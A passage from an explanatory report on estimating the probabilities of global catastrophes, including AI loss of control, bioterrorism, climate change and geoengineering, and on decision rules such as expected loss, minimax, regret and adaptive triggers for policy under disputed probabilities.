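Many of the probabilities used so far are for events that have never happened, such as humanity losing control of AI. People estimate such probabilities by counting past events, modeling causes, pooling expert opinions, asking conditional questions or writing scenarios. Counting needs the most evidence and scenarios need the least. One chain of effects may call for more than one method. For example, to estimate how warming affects the risk of war, an assessor could use physics to estimate the temperature, past harvests to estimate the effect on crops, and expert opinion to estimate the risk of war.

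### Counting past events

Past frequencies work best for estimating the risk of natural hazards with long records. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, estimates that an asteroid about 3 kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly every 10 million years. It also estimates that a super-eruption happens about every 15,000 years, which gives a 0.2 per cent chance of one in the next 30 years.

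A short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. Even if the annual chance of an AI catastrophe were 26 per cent, the world would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. A long record doesn't help much either if conditions have changed. Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, but never on a planet 3°C warmer than before industrialisation.

Researchers can still use observed frequencies to estimate some effects of climate change, such as how much maize farmers lose in hot years. For self-improving AI, these frequencies provide little more than a trend in capability, and an intelligence explosion would break that trend.

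When an estimated frequency is out of date, supposedly rare events start to cluster. If a river chosen in advance has three "once-a-century" floods in a decade, either the estimate is wrong or an event with a probability below 1 in 5,000 has happened. We would get no such warning of human extinction, because anyone alive to check the record will find no human extinctions in it.

### Modelling causes

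A causal model divides the path to a disaster into steps and estimates each one. Climate models do this well for temperature. Willis and colleagues report a probability of less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C. That looks low, given the 5 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide causes at least 5°C of warming, though some of that warming would come after 2100.

For AI, the best risk models each cover one way the technology could change another risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses AI test results to estimate the risk of an epidemic. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per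 cent. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey found a similar increase, from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. But GovAI's model also relies partly on expert opinion, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Neither shows how soon self-improvement would bring such capabilities.

Measurements can expose a faulty model. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Although they understood the physics, they had left out the decay of one ingredient, lithium-7. Models of unprecedented catastrophes can rarely be tested this way, so an assessor has to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

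### Allowing for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is right. Let X be the catastrophe and A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. The case where the report is right adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, roughly 10,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error.

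The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. In their example, Ord and colleagues set it at one in a thousand, which brings the total risk down to just over one in a million, still a thousand times the reported risk.

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower bound on the rate of serious error, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating separately the probability that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. The product of the three is P(A), the probability that the argument is sound.

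Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the model was wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

Small chances of error add up in a long argument. Before an American particle collider opened, physicists calculated that its chance of creating a kind of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk they calculated.

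The safety case had a gap because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument for safety does not mean the danger is real.

Extremely small probability estimates deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at Europe's Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reasoning had a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were also one in a billion, the total risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, practically all of it from the possibility that the reasoning was wrong.

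The same correction applies to Halstead's estimate that warming has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of directly causing extinction. If his argument had a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and the risk were 1 in 1,000 in that case, the total could be about 2 in 100,000, twice his upper limit. The correction usually matters less for large estimates. If Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI had a 1 per cent chance of being baseless, it would fall only to 9.9 per cent. But arguments about AI are much less secure than arguments about colliders, and if the chance of being baseless were 40 per cent, the estimate would fall to 6 per cent.

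Some critics say that this reasoning would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the correction to their own method, and conclude that even if it had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, a reported risk of one in a billion should still rise to about one in 10 million.

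The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Climate models often share assumptions, so agreement among 34 of them is much weaker evidence than 34 independent arguments would be. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to prove that it is real.

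### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When models are unavailable or disputed, assessors can ask experts. The largest such exercise on existential risk ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote up their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

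The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, says it is unclear whether skill at this carries over to predicting distant events. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

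The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

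The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds over four months of discussion, although they could earn money by persuading others.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were.

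The format may be partly to blame. Several participants complained of slow written exchanges and hasty notes, and one had forgotten the details by the time feedback arrived. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42 per cent of them, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously.

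The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.5 per cent, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1 per cent. They may have expected unlisted causes or combinations of causes to account for the rest. The gap could also be statistical, because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians.

They differ even more sharply from Ord on engineered pandemics. He puts the existential risk at about 1 in 30, whereas they put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times lower. Ord's definition is broader and his period is 20 years longer, but this can't plausibly explain the whole difference. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect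 among tournament participants, who are more used to thinking about probabilities.

### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

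Experts and superforecasters had both been too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $3.50 and $4.50.

People who predicted AI progress better are not necessarily more reliable on AI risk. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and short-term accuracy was unrelated to participants' views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that continued existing trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

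Later surveys show that forecasters can overestimate AI too. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, about 5 per cent of those using AI completed the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecast for this figure was 27 per cent. Superforecasters were more accurate here than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

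So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help people at a laboratory bench. An assessor therefore can't correct the risk estimates by simply raising them all. Forecasts about self-improving AI require judging both how fast capability grows and what it changes in the world.

Surveys also go wrong when their categories overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 70 per cent if the risks were independent, but the list as MIT Sloan describes it includes both "AI having dangerous capabilities" and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and a single attack could belong under both.

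### Conditional questions

The test for a meta-risk requires asking two questions: what is the chance of Y by 2040 if X happens by 2030, and what is the chance if X does not happen? For climate change, X might be 3°C of warming and Y a war between nuclear-armed states. For self-improving AI, X might be the full automation of AI research and Y an engineered pandemic.

The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI, but a survey afterwards did. The superforecasters who answered it had put that risk at 0.225 per cent by 2100, but gave 1 per cent on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The AI experts went from 2 to 6 per cent on the same assumption. Like Ord's conditional estimate, these answers cover only AI's direct danger.

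Conditional answers can also reveal inconsistencies. The total risk must be at least the chance of the condition multiplied by the risk if it occurs. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' figures for both risks can therefore give artificial general intelligence by 2070 at most a 22.5 per cent chance (0.225 divided by 1). With the experts' figures, the limit is 33 per cent. Someone who thinks it will more likely than not arrive by then has to change at least one of the risk figures.

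The biological survey came closer to the right form. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated the risk of an epidemic in 2028 under 13 scenarios for what AI could do. Leading generalist forecasters gave similar estimates.

Good conditions are hard to choose. Suppose an assessor puts the risk of a disaster at 10 per cent and is considering two questions, each with a 20 per cent chance of a "yes". A "yes" to the first would raise the estimate to 30 per cent and a "no" would lower it to 5 per cent. For the second, the estimates would be 11 and 9.75 per cent. Only the first question is worth watching, because either answer to the second would barely change the estimate.

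*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find useful questions by asking 21 AI experts to map how earlier events would change their estimate of a later one. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the four most informative questions to public forecasts. *CruxBench* (2026) gives AI systems a similar task. Asked whether America will have a recession within two years, for instance, a system might suggest asking whether investment in AI data centres will stall in the next six months.

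People who disagree about a risk may need different questions to change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, those worried about AI said they would change their minds mostly because of progress in making AI safe, while sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. The two groups could watch the same events for years without agreeing any more than they do now. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using someone else's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities, which would at least show where the two people disagree.

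Published lists rarely contain conditional forecasts, partly because there are so many to make. Six hazards need six ordinary forecasts but 60 conditional ones, because each hazard could affect the other five, and each of those 30 effects requires a forecast with the first hazard and one without it. One tournament participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question. Few experts know two hazards well, and reports usually give each hazard its own chapter. For example, the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report describes its risks as "deeply interconnected" but covers each in a separate section.

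Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If the condition never occurs, nobody can check the forecast. Even if AI reached the level described in the biological survey, nobody could tell from one year without an epidemic whether the annual risk was 0.3 per cent or 1.5 per cent.

The answers can also mix cause with correlation, as with Ord's question about great-power peace. Question writers can reduce this problem by specifying what is the same in the two worlds being compared, such as the rules on synthetic DNA.

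### Scenarios and the RAND assessment

Scenarios describe how a disaster could unfold, but not how likely it is. The RAND assessment, which followed the 2022 Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, relied mainly on scenarios. According to the wiki PolicyRisk, the law requires an estimate of the probability of a global catastrophe within 30 years. Willis and colleagues gave probabilities for some hazards but declined to centre the report on them.

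They asked the same questions about six hazards: what could cause a catastrophe, what harm it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. Harm included deaths, damage to ecosystems, unstable societies and reduced human capabilities.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky | Steady or falling |
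| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Good on past eruptions, limited on global effects | Steady or falling |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Rising |
| Climate change | 2°C likely, above 4°C less than 1% | Good on near-term temperature, uncertain on tipping points | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
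| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Willis and colleagues considered AI so new that they would not trust estimates even from a structured survey of experts.

They did recognise AI as a meta-risk, though without using the term. The first consequence they list for AI is that it "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also name interactions among hazards as one of four factors that determine how the risks are changing. But their assessments of individual hazards concentrate on direct effects and don't estimate, for example, how much more dangerous AI makes pandemics.

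This also affects the report's advice, which lists ways to recover from every other hazard but marks response and recovery for AI as "not applicable" because the possible outcomes are too uncertain. That makes sense for a hostile superintelligence, but less so for the risks that AI amplifies, since hospitals would need much the same supplies in an AI-assisted pandemic as in any other.

Scenarios are most useful for finding places to intervene. For example, a scenario in which someone uses AI to make a pathogen includes ordering DNA, and a government can add a check at that step without knowing how likely the whole sequence is. Climate scenarios can show whether a country's food reserves would last through two bad harvests in a row.

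When scenarios fail, it is usually because nobody had written down what actually happened. Vivid scenarios can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse in 2040, for example, depends on several separate problems all occurring.

### Whether to publish numbers

Willis and colleagues give two main reasons for not relying on probabilities: the evidence is too sparse for many of the hazards, and the hazards are so different that ranking them by a single number would hide more information than it conveyed. A 1 in 15,000 annual chance of a super-eruption is estimated from geological evidence, while a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe comes from a survey of 30 people, although the two figures look like the same kind of fact when printed side by side.

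*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues instead that a decision-maker often has no alternative to rough probabilities. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had warned about the launch without data from a large set of trials, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough or the available measures are poor enough.

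Spending decisions can reveal a government's unstated judgement about how likely a disaster is. Suppose spending a billion dollars would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost 10 trillion. A government that cares only about the expected cost should pay if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 10,000. If it refuses both to estimate the chance and to pay, it is acting as if the chance were lower, without giving a figure that others could challenge.

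The RAND report also contains such judgements, because saying that a risk is rising, or that 4°C of warming has less than a 1 per cent chance, requires weighing uncertain evidence. Its objection to ranking unlike hazards is stronger than its objection to estimating at all. Rough estimates for a single hazard are still useful because other people can find the step they disagree with. Readers of Clare's war model, for example, could see that it assumed a quick recovery and object to that.

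Forecasts may also improve. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that even modest gains, limited to the next one to five years, could save an enormous number of lives in expectation. The tournament gives some support to the hope for modest gains, since pooled forecasts were more accurate than individual ones, but it does not yet support the idea that anyone can forecast 2100.

An assessor should publish a range, explain where it came from, and keep estimates based on geological evidence separate from those based on opinion. For a meta-risk, the assessor should give a range for the difference between the two conditional forecasts as well as for the total. Sometimes a range will be too wide to help. If estimates of the probability of nuclear war run from negligible to over 80 per cent, their average mostly reflects whose estimates the assessor included, and a government may do better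 with a decision rule that doesn't need a probability.

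## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

People who disagree about how likely a disaster is may still have to choose a policy together. Suppose a government has three options for self-improving AI. It can let developers proceed, make them pause, or let them proceed with triggers, which are observable thresholds fixed in advance that oblige someone to act. Here, developers would have to stop if they reached a trigger. The table gives invented losses for each option in three possible futures, on a scale where 100 is the worst.

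| Policy | A: self-improvement stalls | B: it succeeds under control | C: it succeeds out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pause | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Proceed with triggers | 4 | 8 | 55 |

A pause delays useful technology, which is a greater loss in B, where the technology works, than in A. In C, the extra time to prepare reduces the loss from 100 to 40. Triggers cause less delay than a pause if development goes well, but if it goes badly, they stop it later than a pause would.

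### Three rules and three answers

The most familiar rule is to minimise expected loss, the average of the losses weighted by their probabilities. If A has a 60 per cent chance, B 35 per cent and C 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5 for proceeding, about 8 for triggers and 15 for a pause, so the rule favours proceeding.

Minimising expected loss uses all the available information, and over a long series of unrelated decisions it will probably lead to smaller total losses than other rules. But a catastrophe that ended the series would leave no later decisions to make up for it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) also objects that probabilities of existential catastrophe are too uncertain for such calculations and can make personal judgements look scientific. Large enough stakes can also determine the result even when the probability is tiny. The paper cites Bostrom's argument that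 even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives.

The minimax rule needs no probabilities because it compares only the worst loss under each policy. Those losses are 100 for proceeding, 55 for triggers and 40 for a pause, so the rule favours the pause. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, suggest it as one way to choose between responses to existential risk. The rule suits a government that cannot survive a bad enough outcome, or one that has no idea how likely the outcomes are. But it would still favour the pause if C had a one in a billion chance, or if pausing led to a loss of 39 in both of the other futures. The result also depends on how bad a future the analyst thought to include.

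A government can also choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what it loses in a given future and the least it could have lost in that future.

| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Pause | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Proceed with triggers | 4 | 8 | 15 | 15 |

This rule favours triggers. It is attractive mainly because it penalises needless caution as well as recklessness. Oddly, though, adding an option that the government would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a permanent worldwide ban, with losses of 60, 80 and 10. The least possible loss in C is now 10, so the largest regret rises to 45 for triggers but only to 30 for a pause. The ban's largest regret is 80, so the government rejects it, but it now prefers the pause to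 triggers.

### A range of probabilities

The government may not need an exact probability for C. If the probabilities of A and B stay in the same ratio, proceeding has the lowest expected loss when C's probability is below about 11 per cent, triggers when it is between about 11 and 35 per cent, and a pause when it is higher. Two ministers who put C at 15 and 30 per cent can therefore both support triggers without settling their disagreement.

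Ministers whose probability estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold have a harder problem. Superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1 per cent, and AI experts put it at 12 per cent. With the losses in this table, the lower figure would favour proceeding and the higher one would narrowly favour triggers, although neither is exactly a forecast of C.

Robust decision making, a method developed largely at RAND, is meant for this kind of disagreement. Analysts test each policy under many sets of assumptions, identify when it fails badly, and prefer a policy that does tolerably well under most of the sets. A simple version for this choice varies only the probability of C.

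| Probability of C | Expected loss: proceed | Expected loss: pause | Expected loss: triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 26.8 | 30.2 |

Triggers are the best policy in only one row, but in the other rows they are at most about 5 points worse than the best. Proceeding is 23 points worse than the best policy in the last row, and a pause is 13 points worse in the first. A real analysis would also vary the losses, since they are no more certain than the probabilities.

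The method is useful because it identifies which assumptions matter. It still requires some judgement about likelihood, because someone has to decide which assumptions to test. If the analysts had tested only probabilities below 5 per cent, proceeding would have looked robust.

### The precautionary principle and fat tails

Governments agreed to a weak version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out the argument that developers should proceed because C is unproven, but it doesn't help a government choose between a pause and triggers. A stronger version forbids any activity until its supporters show that it is safe. That would stop developers from proceeding, but arguably it would also forbid a pause, because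 nobody can show that a pause is safe either.

The economist Martin Weitzman tried to derive a precautionary principle from expected loss itself. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that the expected harm from warming may have no upper limit. Suppose, for example, that a loss of 10 has a 1 per cent chance, and that each disaster ten times as bad is a tenth as likely. Each disaster then adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as more are included. If each were only a hundredth as likely as the one before, the total would level off at about 0.11.

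A distribution has a fat tail if, as in the first series, the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. A result more than three standard deviations above the average has a 0.13 per cent chance under a normal bell curve and a 1.5 per cent chance under a fat-tailed distribution that Conte and Kelly (2021) use for comparison in *Understanding the Improbable*.

Weitzman's argument has three steps:

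1. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so scientists have to estimate this from limited evidence. Even if the outcomes would follow a bell curve for any given strength, allowing for all the possible strengths produces a fat tail. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.
2. In the formula economists commonly use, an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing.
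3. In the worst futures, this value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite.

He illustrated the tail with the earlier formula for climate feedbacks, where *g* is their strength. Averaging 22 studies gave roughly a 5 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 7°C of warming, which corresponds to a *g* above 0.83. He then added 0.067 to *g* to account for gases that warming releases from soils and permafrost. This raised the warming with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded from 7°C to 11.5°C, and the warming with a 1 per cent chance from 10°C to 22.6°C. These figures now look high because the IPCC has since narrowed its range for climate sensitivity.

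Weitzman assumed a floor for consumption, below which civilisation would die, so his analysis did not imply that society should spend everything on preventing warming. He tied the floor to how much people would pay to survive. If survival is worth 100 times present consumption, the floor is about 1 per cent of that consumption, and an extra unit there is worth roughly 10,000 times as much as it is today. If survival is worth 1,000 times present consumption, the floor falls to 0.1 per cent and the multiple rises to about a million. The answer is finite, but it depends heavily on the value of survival, which nobody knows. Weitzman called the result a "generalized precautionary principle" and admitted that he didn't know how much caution it justified. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

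### Replies to Weitzman

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, rejected the second step. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula, the world should pay that sum however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely, but not infinitely, bad.

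He also doubted that the tail is fat enough. In a simplified version of the model, the result holds only if risk aversion exceeds one plus the exponent that describes how fast the tail shrinks. Nordhaus looked at economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1 per cent of cases, and the exponent was mostly between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to exceed 4, but Weitzman used 2. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a collapsing country can get food and loans from healthy ones, which would not be possible if the whole planet were collapsing.

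Nordhaus's statistical objection is stronger. Weitzman averaged the extreme values from the 22 studies, so a small study with a very wide range counted as much as a large, precise one. Combining the evidence properly would give a thinner tail. Nordhaus also used ice-core records to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming.

In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick traces the infinite result to an approximation of economic growth and an extreme restriction on passing wealth between generations. He finds that using an exact measure of growth removes the infinity except in a trivial case.

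Replacing an infinite loss with a finite one may not change the policy much. Conte and Kelly describe a study which found that people should give up 10 per cent of consumption every year to prevent all warming if the lowest possible consumption is 0.5 per cent of today's level, and 99 per cent if it is one ten-millionth. In Nordhaus's own model, an economy without carbon emissions would cost about 7.4 per cent of world output. If people should give up more than that to prevent warming, finite and infinite losses both justify cutting emissions to zero. Other studies in Conte and Kelly's review find that people should give up much less, 3 to 5 per cent, when they assume that extreme heat does less economic damage.

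A policy may also be unable to save everything that is at stake. Nordhaus points out that if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they should have no influence on spending. Likewise, the severity of an AI catastrophe is no reason to adopt a pause or trigger that would not make it any less likely.

Cremer and Kemp suggest setting a threshold of plausibility and ignoring risks below it. Weitzman considered such cut-offs arbitrary, because they treat a small, imprecise probability as if it were exactly zero. He also recognised that his own argument has a practical limit, because half a dozen other dangers might have fat tails, including pandemics and "runaway computer systems", and so might remedies such as geoengineering. If the expected losses on both sides are unlimited, a government cannot decide what to do by comparing them.

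### Adaptive plans and triggers that fail

An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, what evidence would change the plan, and how to keep the alternatives available. Examples include proceeding with triggers and building a low sea wall for a city on foundations strong enough for a higher one.

Keeping options open can mean acting early. As Weitzman noted, accumulated greenhouse gases may be very damaging and hard to remove, but money spent on clean energy that proves partly unnecessary is also hard to recover. Models that Conte and Kelly review suggest a compromise. In one, governments cut emissions more at first than they would if they knew how sensitive the climate was. After observing temperatures for a few decades, they can adjust, and the best policy ends up close to what it would have been with full knowledge. Feedbacks that warm the planet quickly also become apparent quickly, while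 slow ones are harder to detect but leave more time to respond.

Self-improving AI may not allow this much time. If progress accelerated within months, developers might not get a clear warning until it was too late to stop. They might also miss a warning because a test measured the wrong skill, or officials might see the warning and decide not to act.

The original table's most serious omission is the possibility that the trigger fails. The loss of 55 in C applies only if the trigger works. If it fails, the loss is 100, as if there had been no trigger. If triggers fail one time in three, the average loss in C is 70, and triggers minimise expected loss only when the probability of C is between about 15 and 21 per cent, instead of 11 to 35. If they fail nearly half the time, they never minimise expected loss.

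Under the other rules, even a lower failure rate counts against triggers. With the average loss in C, the regret rule favours a pause once the failure rate exceeds one in nine. If the government treats failure as a separate future, triggers have a largest regret of 60, the same as proceeding, and a worst loss of 100.

The probabilities in the table also stay the same whichever policy is chosen. In practice, safety research during a pause might make C less likely, while a pause that drove development into secret military projects might make it more likely. The losses should also include effects on other risks. For example, two rival powers that negotiated a pause might trust each other more and be less likely to go to war, but if one threatened the other into pausing, trust could fall and war could become more likely. Finally, a single figure for each loss doesn't show who bears it. People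 who are seriously ill now may bear most of the loss from a delay, while people not yet born may get most of the benefit.

### Solar geoengineering

Response risk is the risk created by measures taken against another risk. Beard and Kemp note that the IPCC now considers it alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. These measures can also have unplanned benefits, such as the lives saved by cleaner air when a country stops burning coal.

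Stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering, is the clearest example of a response that could change many other risks. Aircraft or other machines would put particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back to space and cool the surface, much as a large volcanic eruption does. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites estimates that the method could cost as little as several billion dollars a year and be ready in about ten years. It might cool the planet fast enough to save an ice sheet close to its tipping point. But it could damage the ozone layer and shift rainfall, and it would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic.

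The particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. Carbon dioxide lasts far longer and would keep building up if emissions continued. If greenhouse gases would have warmed the planet by 4°C but the particles held warming at 1.5°C, stopping the injections would let the remaining 2.5°C of warming occur. Computer simulations suggest a rate of about 2°C per decade, which Baum and colleagues describe as ten times the current rate of warming. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock. Farmers and ecosystems would have little more than a decade to adapt to changes that would otherwise have taken generations.

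A society that could restart the injections would have a strong reason to do so. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, describe a buffer of several months after the injections stop in which restarting them would prevent the shock, so a brief technical failure or political dispute might do little harm.

In the double catastrophe, the injections stop because a pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster has left society unable to continue them. Survivors who are already short of food, medicine and working governments then face rapid warming. Baum and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible worst case, though they give no probability for it. Tang and Kemp add another possible trigger, an extreme solar storm, which could disable electricity grids for months or years.

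Geoengineering therefore creates a latent risk. Beard and Kemp expect it to reduce the danger in an average future but make the worst futures worse. Not every combination of catastrophes would be worse, however, since Baum and colleagues mention that a nuclear winter might partly offset intense warming.

Baum and colleagues find that the decision depends on whether a global catastrophe is more likely from climate change alone or from the double catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that climate change alone has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that geoengineering would reduce this to 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that another disaster has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the injections and that, if that happens, the resulting shock has a 30 per cent chance of turning a recoverable disaster into a global catastrophe.

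- Without geoengineering, the risk is 3 per cent.
- With geoengineering, the risk is 0.5 per cent plus 30 per cent of 5 per cent, or 2 per cent.

Geoengineering looks worthwhile in this example. But if advanced AI made engineered pandemics easier, the chance of a disaster that stops the injections might rise from 5 to 10 per cent. The risk with geoengineering would then be 3.5 per cent, and it would be better to do without it, although nothing about the climate had changed. This is why Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* argues that researchers can answer the question only by studying the catastrophes together.

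According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the rule assumes that society's goal is to minimise the risk of global catastrophe and that injecting aerosols is the best form of geoengineering. It also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. If the double catastrophe were twice as bad, the first example would be a near tie, at 3.5 on the new scale with geoengineering and 3 without it.

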